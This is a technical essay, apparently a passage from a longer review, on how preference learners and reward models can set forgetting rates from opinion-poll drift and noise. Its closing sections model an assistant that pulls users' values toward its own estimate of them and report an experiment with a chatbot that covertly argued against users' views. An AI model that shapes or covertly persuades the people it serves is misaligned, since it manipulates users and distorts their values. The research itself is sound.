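Asking people the same question twice is a direct way to measure noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and their features shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

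On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from that person's usual choice. Difficult comparisons, with more considerations on each side, produced more reversals. If the reversals are pure noise, the variance of one label is between 564 and 1,600. With one label a day and a drift of 1 point a year in the probability of choosing a given patient, the best memory for tracking a single person would be between 454 and 764 days. A learner that tracks a whole population needs a longer memory if its labels come from randomly chosen people, because differences between people add to the noise.

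Some of the reversals may reflect real changes of opinion rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would produce the same disagreement at every interval. A designer can estimate noise and change separately, because disagreement between two answers in the same session mostly measures noise, and the growth in disagreement over longer intervals measures change.

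However, two weeks is a short time for estimating drift over years. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions as the study went on, considering fewer features of the patients. They may have done this because they were answering hundreds of similar questions, in which case projecting the change over a year would greatly overstate how fast people's values change.

Researchers have often tested preference learners on changes they created themselves. Son and colleagues set the forgetting factor for one data set from the date at which their simulated preferences switched. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 50 of 100 and 0.77 for one at step 80. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy note that real preferences usually drift gradually, and tested a case in which preferences moved over three rounds of training and then stopped. Both experiments show how a method performs under a known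 change, but neither provides a value of s² for real people.

### The log-odds scale

Preference models usually work with scores instead of percentages. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models use, each answer has a score, and the probability that people prefer the first of two answers is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the difference between their scores. Solving for θ gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of preferring the first answer. Using a drift estimate from polls in such a model means converting it from percentage points to log-odds.

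For small changes, the conversion divides by p(1 − p), with p written as a proportion:

standard deviation of drift in log-odds = s/(p(1 − p))

noise variance of one label in log-odds = 1/(p(1 − p))

When people are evenly split, p(1 − p) is 0.25, a drift of 0.01 (1 point) a year becomes 0.04, and the noise variance of a label is 4. With one label a day, the memory is √(4 × 365/0.04²) = 955 days, as before. Shephard points out that rescaling the data leaves q unchanged, so a correct conversion cannot change the memory. A designer who used the noise variance of 4 but left the drift at 0.01 would get 3,821 days, four times too long.

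The choice of scale matters more when one drift figure is used for many questions. Moving from 90% to 91% takes a larger change in log-odds than moving from 50% to 51%, so a drift that is fixed on one scale varies on the other. The table compares a fixed drift in percentage points with a fixed drift in log-odds, assuming one label a day.

| Share preferring the first answer | Memory if drift is 1 point a year | Memory if drift is 0.04 log-odds a year |
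|---|---|---|
| 50% | 955 days | 955 days |
| 75% | 827 days | 1,103 days |
| 90% | 573 days | 1,592 days |

Under the first assumption, a learner should forget faster on questions where most people agree, and under the second, more slowly. Poll series could help decide between the assumptions by showing whether lopsided opinions move less in percentage points than evenly divided ones. A learner with a single λ for all comparisons cannot follow either pattern exactly.

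Chess ratings have long raised the same problem, since players' strengths change and each game is a noisy comparison of two players. The Elo system moves a player's rating by a fixed multiple of the gap between the actual and the expected result. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) derives rating methods from approximate Kalman filters and uses the same framework to compare Elo with two later systems, Glicko and TrueSkill. In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) let skills drift in continuous time and matches occur at irregular intervals. A preference learner can use a similar method, with answers in place of players. An approximate update for one comparison has four steps.

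1. Add s² to the variance of θ for every day since the last label, with s in log-odds.
2. Calculate p from the current θ.
3. Calculate the new variance, 1/(1/variance + p(1 − p)).
4. Move θ by the new variance times (y − p), where y is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise.

When opinion is evenly divided, labels arrive once a day and the drift is 0.04 a year, the new variance settles at about 0.0042. A single label then moves θ by 0.0021, or about 0.05 percentage points. This version accounts for the number of days between labels, while a forgetting factor applied per label applies the same discount whether the gap is a minute or a year.

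### Forgetting as an assumption about change

A forgetting factor contains a hidden assumption about how much the world changes. Recursive least squares, a standard algorithm that updates the coefficients of a linear model with each new observation, makes the assumption easy to see. Without forgetting, the variance of its estimates only shrinks as data accumulate. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, describe the result as sluggish adaptation that eventually cannot track changing coefficients. With forgetting, the algorithm divides the variance by λ before each new observation:

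P/λ = P + (1/λ − 1)P

Here P is the variance left after the previous observation. A Kalman filter for a random walk would add Q at this point, so (1/λ − 1)P takes the place of Q. Lai and Bernstein (2024) prove in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* that the two algorithms are then the same. They also list the state noise (the assumed variance of true change) for seven variants of forgetting.

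In the steady state of the daily poll example, P is 0.43 and 1/λ − 1 is 0.21. Their product is 0.09, exactly the variance of the daily shocks. Designers can also work backwards from a forgetting factor to the signal-to-noise ratio for which it is best:

q = (1 − λ)²/λ

Durham University's lecture notes *Discounting* give 0.9 to 0.99 as the typical range for such factors. With one poll of 1,000 people a day, 0.9 suits opinion that typically moves about 3 points in a year, and 0.99 suits opinion that moves about 0.3 points. A designer who finds λ hard to choose may find it easier to judge how far opinion moves in a year.

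Forgetting and a random walk are equivalent only in the steady state. With a forgetting factor, the assumed change is proportional to the current uncertainty, so the model treats a person's values as changing faster when its estimates of them are less certain. But people's values don't change faster because a system has stopped collecting data on them.

### When data stop informing some values

A learner that tracks many values rarely gets information about all of them. Suppose it gives one weight to honesty and another to brevity, and in every comparison the more honest answer is also shorter by the same amount. The learner can then estimate the sum of the two weights from the labels, but not how the sum divides between them. Ordinary forgetting discounts old information about both the sum and the division, but new labels replace only the information about the sum, so uncertainty about the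 division grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step, without limit.

Engineers call this covariance windup. According to *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024), it makes estimates very sensitive to noise. The usual safeguard is persistent excitation, which requires the data to inform every combination of coefficients within some fixed number of steps. Feedback from users may not meet this requirement, because the learner's designers may have little control over which subjects come up.

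*SIFt-RLS* offers a remedy that does not require it. At each step, the algorithm identifies which combinations of coefficients the new observation informs, applies the forgetting factor only to old information about those combinations, and then updates the estimates. Lai and Bernstein prove that the variance stays between fixed limits even when some combinations receive no data. The drawback is that the algorithm treats those combinations as constant.

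The label example shows how large the difference is. Suppose a learner has received 100 yes-or-no labels a day about a value that drifts by 1 point a year, then receives none about it for a year while other labels keep arriving. The variance of its estimate is 0.26 when those labels stop. The table gives the variance after the gap and the gain for the first new day of 100 labels.

| Method | Variance after a year | Gain for the first 100 labels |
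|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting, λ = 0.99 per day | 11.9 | 0.32 |
| Forgetting only where data arrive | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Random walk with the correct drift | 1.26 | 0.05 |

A year of drift adds 1 to the variance, so the last row is correct. With ordinary forgetting, the learner's estimate moves about seven times too far on the first day. If those 100 labels were 10 points off, the estimate would move by 3.2 points instead of 0.5. If the learner forgets only where data arrive, it adjusts too slowly to what changed during the gap.

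Ordinary forgetting does little harm over short gaps. After ten days without labels, it gives almost the same variance as the random walk, 0.29. The two variances diverge later because repeated division by λ makes the variance grow exponentially, while a random walk adds the same amount each day. The Durham notes describe this problem in forecasts several steps ahead. Their solution is to calculate the implied state noise once, from the last step with data, and add that fixed amount for every later step.

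The fixed amount is only as accurate as the λ used to calculate it. A designer with a separate estimate of drift can add s² directly and set it separately for each value, so that the learner discounts old data quickly for preferred answer length and slowly for honesty. If users have not mentioned a value in a year, the learner has no data on its recent drift, and a long-running opinion series on the same subject may be the best available source for s².

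## Learning when some changes fade and others arrive at once

When opinion has both a trend and a temporary component, the best memory length depends on whether the learner is estimating what people think today or only the part of it that will last.

### Today's opinion and its lasting part

The daily example series shows how much the two answers can differ. It has one poll of 1,000 people a day, a trend with daily steps of 0.05 points, and a transient with a standard deviation of 2 points and φ = 0.95. The table compares the error variance of learners with a single forgetting factor to that of a Kalman filter that estimates the trend and the transient separately.

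| Memory | Error variance for today's opinion | Error variance for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.79 | 4.07 |
| 32 days | 2.47 | 1.61 |
| 250 days | 4.01 | 0.61 |
| Kalman filter with both states | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A memory of about 3 days is best for estimating today's opinion, and about 250 days is close to best for estimating the trend. Using either memory for the other estimate makes the error variance at least five times as large. The 32-day memory would be right for this trend if polling error were the only noise, but here it does badly for both.

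The trend needs such a long memory because a learner that wants only the trend has to treat the transient as noise. Polling errors average out quickly, since each day's error is independent of the last. The transient averages out slowly, since most of today's reaction is still there tomorrow. A one-point shock to the transient adds 1 point to today's reading, φ to tomorrow's, φ² to the next day's, and so on, for a total of

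1 + φ + φ² + … = 1/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.95, the total is 20 points. In a long average, each shock therefore counts 20 times, and the transient has the same effect as independent daily noise with a variance of

σ²/(1 − φ)²

where σ² is the variance of the transient's daily shocks. This quantity is the transient's long-run variance. In the example, σ² is 0.39, so the long-run variance is 156, and polling error adds another 2.5. When change is slow, the best memory is about the square root of the noise variance divided by the variance of the trend steps. Without the transient, that is √(2.5/0.0025), or 32 days. With it, the memory is √(158.5/0.0025), or 252 days.

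The approximation works only when the memory is much longer than the transient. The next table compares it with the exact best memory, keeping the transient's standard deviation at 2 points.

| φ | Half-life of the transient | Approximate memory | Exact best memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transient | – | 32 days | 32 days |
| 0.80 | 3.1 days | 124 days | 120 days |
| 0.95 | 13.5 days | 252 days | 233 days |
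| 0.99 | 69 days | 565 days | 467 days |

In this case, an estimate of persistence helps set the rate of forgetting. Longer-lasting transients require a longer memory because they take more days of data to average out. But the simple rule λ = φ makes the memory far too short, at 20 days when φ is 0.95 and 100 days when φ is 0.99.

Because the memory grows roughly with the square root of the half-life, a poor estimate of φ increases the error only moderately. An analyst who estimated φ as 0.80 when it was 0.95 would choose a memory of 120 days instead of 233 and raise the error variance from 0.60 to 0.72. The variance of the trend steps is a greater worry, because maximum likelihood often estimates it as zero.

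### Keeping two estimates

A learner can avoid the choice by estimating both today's opinion and the trend. The Kalman filter does this, but in the example two simple learners, one with a 3-day memory and one with a 250-day memory, have error variances within about 5% of the filter's. The difference between their estimates is a rough measure of the current transient. The filter's main advantages are that it handles gaps in the data and gives a margin of error for each estimate.

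Yehuda Koren took a similar approach to film ratings on Netflix, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. Koren objected that giving less weight to old ratings discards too much information about a person's long-term tastes. His model instead has one component for the lasting signal and another for transient noise.

### Restarting after a sudden change

An estimate with a long memory adjusts slowly to a large, lasting change. With a 250-day memory, it takes almost six months to reflect half of a permanent jump. One remedy is to shorten the memory after a jump, as the polling site 50+1 does by hand.

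Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, proved that automating this has an advantage in the worst case. They studied noisy sequences whose total movement over n steps is limited but can be gradual or abrupt. If a forecaster gives past readings fixed weights, as windows and forgetting factors do, its total squared error can grow at least as fast as √n. Their algorithm, ARROWS, keeps the growth to about n^(1/3), the slowest rate possible. Over 10,000 steps, √n is 100 and n^(1/3) is about 22, although the actual errors also depend on constant factors.

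ARROWS forecasts with the average of all readings since its last restart. After each new reading, it does the following.

1. Compare the averages of neighbouring blocks of readings, using blocks of several lengths.
2. Discard differences small enough to be noise.
3. Restart the average if the remaining differences are large enough.

The memory therefore grows in quiet periods and shrinks after a jump. The designer has to specify the size of the noise but not the total amount of movement.

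The proof assumes that noise is independent from one reading to the next, but a fading reaction is correlated across readings. ARROWS would treat a large reaction as real movement and might restart when it arrived and again as it faded. That is reasonable for tracking current opinion, but each restart would discard the long record that the learner needs to average out transients and estimate the trend.

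### Running several memories at once

Wang and colleagues' method, MELO, does not need to detect changes. They trained seven models to forecast French electricity demand on data from 2012 to 2018, then left them unchanged. Sixteen correctors, with memories ranging from 20 days to unlimited, each combined the seven forecasts by least squares. MELO took a weighted average of the seven original forecasts and the 16 corrected ones.

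The test covered 746 days from January 2019, including France's first Covid-19 lockdown in spring 2020. MELO received no information about the lockdown. The table gives the root mean square error in megawatts.

| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts only | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Best single corrector, chosen afterwards | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
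| All 16 correctors | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

The best forgetting factor was 0.9990 before the lockdown (a memory of about 1,000 days), 0.9773 during it (about 44 days) and 0.9997 afterwards (about 3,300 days). A memory that suited normal times was therefore far too long for the lockdown.

Comparing all 16 correctors with the best single one is the fairest way to measure what several memories add. Using all 16 reduced the error by 2% overall and by 8% during the lockdown, even though Wang and colleagues chose the single corrector after seeing the results.

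Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of Kalman filter that use the data to estimate how fast conditions are changing. When combined with the original forecasts in the same way, these filters had overall errors of 680.5 to 722.8 megawatts, all higher than MELO's. On two other data sets, where the original forecasts had nearly the same errors as one another, MELO's gains were below 0.5%.

MELO weights each memory by how well it would have forecast the next reading, so it favours memories suited to today's opinion. In the daily poll example, it would probably favour the shortest memories. To estimate the trend, a designer could instead score each memory on polls taken three months later, when only 1% of today's transient would remain.

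### Total movement and typical movement

MELO's theory leads to a rule for choosing memory that does not assume a random walk. Suppose that the ideal coefficients for combining the forecasts move a total distance P over T steps, and that there are d of them. Wang and colleagues prove that a corrector with memory length h has a total squared error that exceeds the ideal by at most about

C₁dT/h + C₂hP

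where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of using limited data, and the second is the cost of lag. The two balance when h is proportional to √(dT/P). Son and colleagues arrived at the same formula for preference learning, with their limit on total movement, B, in place of P.

Doubling the size of every step in a slowly moving random walk halves the best memory under the Kalman rule, while doubling the total movement shortens the memory by only 29% under the worst-case rule. The rules differ because P is the sum of the sizes of the movements, whereas the variance of a random walk depends on their squares.

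In each row of the table, opinion moves a total of 30 points over 1,000 days, with one poll of 1,000 people a day and no transient. In the last column, the total doubles because the daily movement is twice as large in the first two rows and there are twice as many jumps in the third.

| How opinion moves | Best memory | Best memory with twice the movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points a day, up or down at random | 53 days | 27 days |
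| 0.03 points a day in one direction | 9.5 days | 6.2 days |
| Ten jumps of 3 points | 5.8 days | 4.3 days |

Small random steps mostly cancel out, so old polls stay useful for longer. Jumps cause the most error because the learner's estimate is far from the truth for many days after each one. A worst-case guarantee has to cover large jumps, so a memory chosen for the worst case can be much too short for opinion that moves in small random steps. When extra movement means more jumps of the same size, the Kalman rule also shortens a long memory by 29%.

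The worst-case formula also depends on the units of the coefficients. Using units ten times smaller makes P ten times larger and the memory about three times shorter, although the problem is the same. The constants in the full theorem account for this. The formula is therefore a guide to how memory should change as movement increases, but it cannot give the memory in days by itself.

### Forgetting old preferences at one rate

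NS-DPO, a 2024 method by Son and colleagues, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. NS-DPO adds a date to each pair and applies a forgetting factor.

One test of NS-DPO used real survey answers from several countries. Over 100 time steps, the preferences in the training data moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. With a discount factor of 0.95, NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 60% of preferences at the end, compared with about 55% for methods that did not give older data less weight. Including the time step in the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. The change in opinion was artificial, since no public moved from one country's views to another's.

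In another test, the preferences switched once, from one reward model's to another's. NS-DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than methods without forgetting when the switch came late and affected most of the pairs. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the switch affected 70% of pairs or fewer, and when preferences never changed. None of the tests included a shift that later faded.

The experiments provide little evidence about the formula for choosing the factor. In the simulation where any factor from 0.5 to 0.9 worked about equally well, eight parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps. For that distance, the formula gives 0.94, just above the range of 0.3 to 0.9 that Son and colleagues compared.

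### Forgetting only what has changed

PEARL, the method of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, chooses which of several answers to show a user and learns only from the rating of that answer. It tracks the uncertainty about different combinations of user and answer features, and favours answers with uncertain ratings to learn more about them. Each rating reduces the uncertainty about the combination it concerns. If PEARL's prediction was further off than its recent average for that user, PEARL then raises the uncertainty again for that combination only.

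Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that, if about 5 of 128 dimensions have changed, uniform forgetting adds roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting to have the same effect on those five.

They tested PEARL on PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

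| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Full restart when errors grow | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discounting with a factor of 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Discounting with a factor of 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

When preferences were stable, PEARL scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for a method that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. Selective forgetting therefore lowered the score only slightly in this case.

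The test reversed all of a user's ratings, whereas the motivating example was a user who changes one preference and keeps the others. The result therefore mainly shows the value of forgetting about some users and not others. The benefit also depended on change being sudden. When 75% of users changed over three rounds and then stopped, PEARL scored 0.641 with selective forgetting and 0.639 without it.

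### Whether preferences settle

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy did not test preferences that keep drifting at a constant rate, which they call unrealistic because preferences in practice stabilise after a transition. Researchers can use long-running attitude series to test that assumption, at least for whole populations.

The assumption that opinion settles fails on issues such as same-sex marriage, where opinion moved in one direction for decades, though opinion on the typical survey question comes closer to settling. The assumption is more plausible for individuals, but public opinion can keep drifting even when each person's views have settled, because new generations replace old ones. There is therefore more reason to allow for endless drift in a reward model that serves the whole public than in a system with a separate profile for each user.

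A learner that adapts only by forgetting old data always lags behind a steady trend. If opinion rises by 1.76 points a year, as support for same-sex marriage did, and the learner's memory is 250 days, its estimate stays about 1.2 points too low for as long as the rise continues. Shortening the memory reduces this lag but makes the estimate noisier. Adding the trend's slope to the model as a third hidden state can remove the lag, but the learner must then estimate the slope as well.

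### Learners and real changes in attitudes

No one appears to have used a real time series of attitudes to set a learner's forgetting rate. The closest work uses repeated measurements of people's views for other purposes.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses successive survey waves from China and the United States to model how the values of demographic groups change. It also tests whether a language model can infer attitudes to new social issues from questions it has not seen. The aim is to forecast survey answers, which is a different task from deciding how quickly to discount feedback.

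Keswani and colleagues trained learners on real people's repeated choices about kidney patients. For participants whose answers and decision models were both unstable, a learner trained on one session usually made more errors as more questions passed, and this was clear for three of the four training sessions. This result is direct evidence that real feedback can go out of date within two weeks, but they did not test whether discounting older answers would have helped.

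*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, and a single follow-up cannot show whether the rest lasted. Participants also rated 52 everyday preferences in all seven surveys. Those ratings could give a rough estimate of persistence, though only over three months.

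Li and colleagues used the 17.5% figure to set how often life events changed the preferences of simulated users. They then gave 25 language models six months of each simulated user's conversations and asked which of five replies the user would now prefer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 did worse on preferences that had changed. A version of the newer Gemini 4 scored 63.5% on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences.

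Limiting Claude Opus 4.5 to the ten most recent messages lowered its accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.8%. The simulated users mentioned events such as a new job without saying how their preferences had changed, so the models had to infer the change. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised Gemini 4's accuracy by 11 points over what it achieved with only the relevant conversations. Discounting old statements can help a model respond to new evidence about a preference, but only if the user has given that evidence.

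## Whether a learner should follow what lasts

A designer who wants a learner to follow only the lasting part of opinion can use opinion series to set its memory. Whether the learner should follow only that part is a question about values, and a better model of the polls cannot answer it. The argument for using the series in this way has four premises:

1. The survey question measures what the learner is meant to learn.
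2. The people who answer surveys resemble the people who give the learner feedback.
3. Opinion will keep moving as it has in the past.
4. The learner should follow lasting changes and ignore fading ones.

### What surveys and feedback measure

Survey questions are mostly about policies, groups and leaders, while feedback to an AI system usually consists of ratings of its answers. Support for stricter gun laws can rise without changing which answers about guns people prefer to read.

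Some ratings may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-examined two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, they compared 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

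If people have no opinion, their ratings add noise, which a longer memory can average out. Opinions that people construct on the spot are harder to deal with, because they depend on wording, which differs between surveys and feedback. People can also interpret a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both may rate consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference.

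One defence of the premise is that the learner needs only a rough estimate of how fast opinion moves, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two adds little error. A designer can also ask the survey question of some people who give feedback, repeat it over several months, and check whether their answers and their feedback change together. If the two respond to different events, the survey cannot show which changes in the feedback will last.

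### Who gives the feedback

Pollsters try to represent a whole population, but feedback comes from people who keep using a product or keep accepting paid rating work. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part and 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed may have had steadier views than those who left.

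A change in who gives feedback can look like a lasting change in opinion. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. If the less consistent group grew from half to three-quarters of the raters, the average score would fall by 3.3 points and stay there, even though nobody had changed their mind. Weighting by age or politics would probably not correct this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency.

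The people surveyed and the people who give feedback can hold different views, as long as both groups' views move in similar ways. But groups can also move differently. After George Floyd's murder, Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions on the effects of discrimination, while the national figure returned to its starting point. A designer can instead build a series from survey respondents who resemble the learner's users, though it will be less precise. If 300 of a poll's 1,000 respondents resemble the users, using only those 300 raises the sampling variance from 2.5 to 8.3.

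### Whether past movement is a guide

Opinion may start to move faster than before. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate societies in which conditions usually drift slowly but occasionally change abruptly. They cite technological breakthroughs and ecological crises as events that can make old norms obsolete. An opinion series from a quiet period would contain no such event.

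A moderate change in speed does little harm. If the variance of true change doubles, a learner that keeps its old memory has only about 6% more error variance. A tenfold increase would add about 74%, but it would be easier to notice, because a typical yearly change would be more than three times as large.

A change in persistence is harder to detect. If reactions used to fade within six months and now last for years, nobody can know this until at least six months after the next shock. A designer should therefore start with the old estimate and revise it after seeing how long reactions to new shocks last.

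### Lasting mistakes and brief insights

The premise that a learner should follow lasting change is harder to defend. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study, later retracted, alleging that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella can cause autism. According to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*, the share of children in most of the country who had received a first dose by age two fell to about 81% in 2003–4 and did not reach 90% again until 2011. Doubts about the vaccine persisted after media coverage declined, and the review attributes large measles outbreaks in 2012–13 to the children who had missed the vaccine.

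Few parents would endorse those doubts if they knew the study was wrong. But a learner with a 250-day memory would have absorbed most of them, because it takes in nine-tenths of a lasting change in about 19 months.

Vaccination rates are only indirect evidence of what parents thought, because they measure what parents did. Direct evidence is scarce in the United States too. In *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, Motta and Stecula (2021) used reports of vaccine injuries because there was too little polling on MMR safety from before and after Wakefield's study.

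But a brief reaction can be a response to something real. On 2 September 2015, newspapers around the world published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned on the way to Greece. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. Refugees were still in danger the following May, but public attention had faded. The drowning of 700 refugees that month received considerably less coverage and drew no compassionate response from politicians.

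A learner with a long memory would have changed little in response to a reaction like the one in 2015. If opinion rises by 10 points and the rise fades with a half-life of 13.5 days, a learner with a 250-day memory moves by at most 0.7 points.

In both cases, people's underlying values may not have changed. Parents still wanted to protect their children but held a false belief about the vaccine, and the public may have cared just as much about drowning refugees in 2016 but thought about them less. A learner that could separate values from beliefs and attention would not need to follow either change. But a learner can rarely do this from choices alone, because a parent who refuses a vaccine may either doubt its safety or care little about measles.

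The best defence of the premise is the more modest claim that persistence is easy to measure and is weak evidence that people have thought about a change in their views. People who have held a view for a while have had time to encounter counterarguments. In Coppock's experiments, new information tended to have longer effects than messages that only changed what people had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also list stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, along with consistency across different wordings, ability to predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes.

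Whether a shift in opinion lasts is weak evidence of whether people would endorse it on reflection. Suppose they would endorse half of all shifts, and that 60% of those last a year, compared with 30% of the others. A shift that lasts then has a 67% chance of being one they would endorse, and a shift that fades has a 36% chance. A learner that relied on persistence would do better than chance but would still be wrong about a third of the time.

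The other part of the defence is cost, since many opinion series already exist and repeating questions is cheap. Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 22 minutes, so the 12 repeated questions among the 60 in each session cost about 90 cents per person. Finding out why someone changed an answer takes an interview or a written explanation, which someone else then has to interpret.

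### Changed minds about kidney patients

The kidney study shows why reasons matter. Each hypothetical patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. People reversed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated comparisons. Models of the same person's decisions agreed less over longer intervals, but this relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

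Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise because people reversed more often on comparisons they found difficult. But noise alone would also produce this pattern. Even if neither person ever changes their mind, someone who chooses one patient 90% of the time will pick the other in 10% of repeats, and someone who chooses one patient only 60% of the time will pick the other in 40%.

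They then split the 404 participants at the median on two measures: how consistently a person answered the repeated comparisons, and how well the models from different sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Models across sessions | People | Main change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
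| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change; used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Splitting at the median always labels about half of the people unstable, so these numbers do not measure how common instability is. But when each person had their own model, the prediction error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both.

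Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgement that develops with experience and reflection, from changes caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or other morally arbitrary factors. Alignment should follow only the legitimate changes, but each pattern in the table has more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Those who kept using many features may not have formed a preference yet, or they may have thought each case deserved fresh consideration.

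The right method depends on why people's answers change. Giving recent answers more weight suits legitimate change, while methods that are robust to noise suit lapses of attention. If people are still forming their preferences, the learner should keep asking. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show which explanation is right, and they call for data on people's reasons.

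Measuring persistence would help with only part of this problem, by separating steady change from random reversals. Participants' shift to deciding on fewer features continued from session to session, so a learner that followed lasting change would follow this shift even if fatigue caused it. The study was too short to show whether the shift would have lasted through a longer break, and its participants were laypeople, who may decide differently from medical professionals.

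### When the learner changes what it measures

The argument so far has assumed that opinion moves independently of the learner. If people use an assistant that acts on an estimate of their values, the estimate may influence those values. Tomašev and colleagues model this with two equations, which in simplified form are

M(t + 1) = M(t) + K[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E − V(t)]

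V is the person's values, M is the learner's estimate of them, and E is the set of values that suits current conditions. The first equation describes ordinary learning with gain K. In the second, the assistant pulls the person's values towards its estimate M with strength α, while experience pulls them towards E with strength w. The full model also includes influence from other people and random exploration.

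The default settings are K = 0.1, α = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Without the assistant, a shock to the person's values fades with φ = 0.95 per step. The table shows how much of the shock remains in each case if E stays fixed and the learner starts with the old values.

| Steps after the shock | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 21% | 20% |
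| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |

At first the assistant pulls the person back towards their old values, so the shock fades faster. Meanwhile, the learner's estimate absorbs part of the shock, and the assistant later pulls the person towards that estimate. The half-life of the remaining shock rises from 13.5 steps to about 31.

Using this persistence to set the learner's memory would make the problem worse, because the learner would be measuring persistence it had created. Under the simple rule that sets the forgetting factor equal to φ, a memory of 10 steps produces shocks whose later decay implies a memory of 46 steps. A 46-step memory then leads to one of 151 steps, and each further round roughly triples the memory.

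A developer who checks only how well the learner matches its users could also miss this influence. If E moves at a steady rate, people's values trail it by 20 steps without the assistant and by 40 steps with the assistant. But the gap between the learner's estimate and the person's values is 10 steps' worth of change however strong the influence is.

### How large the influence might be

The default value of α is an assumption, and experiments give mixed evidence about how large such influence is. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.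 Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. A one-point shift is small for eight weeks of persuasion, but it is more than the 0.6 points or so that opinion typically moves in that time with daily shocks of 0.08 points, the size implied by Rosenfeld's median attitude question. The covert chatbot opposed each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, but a system that leaned the same way with everyone could move average opinion.

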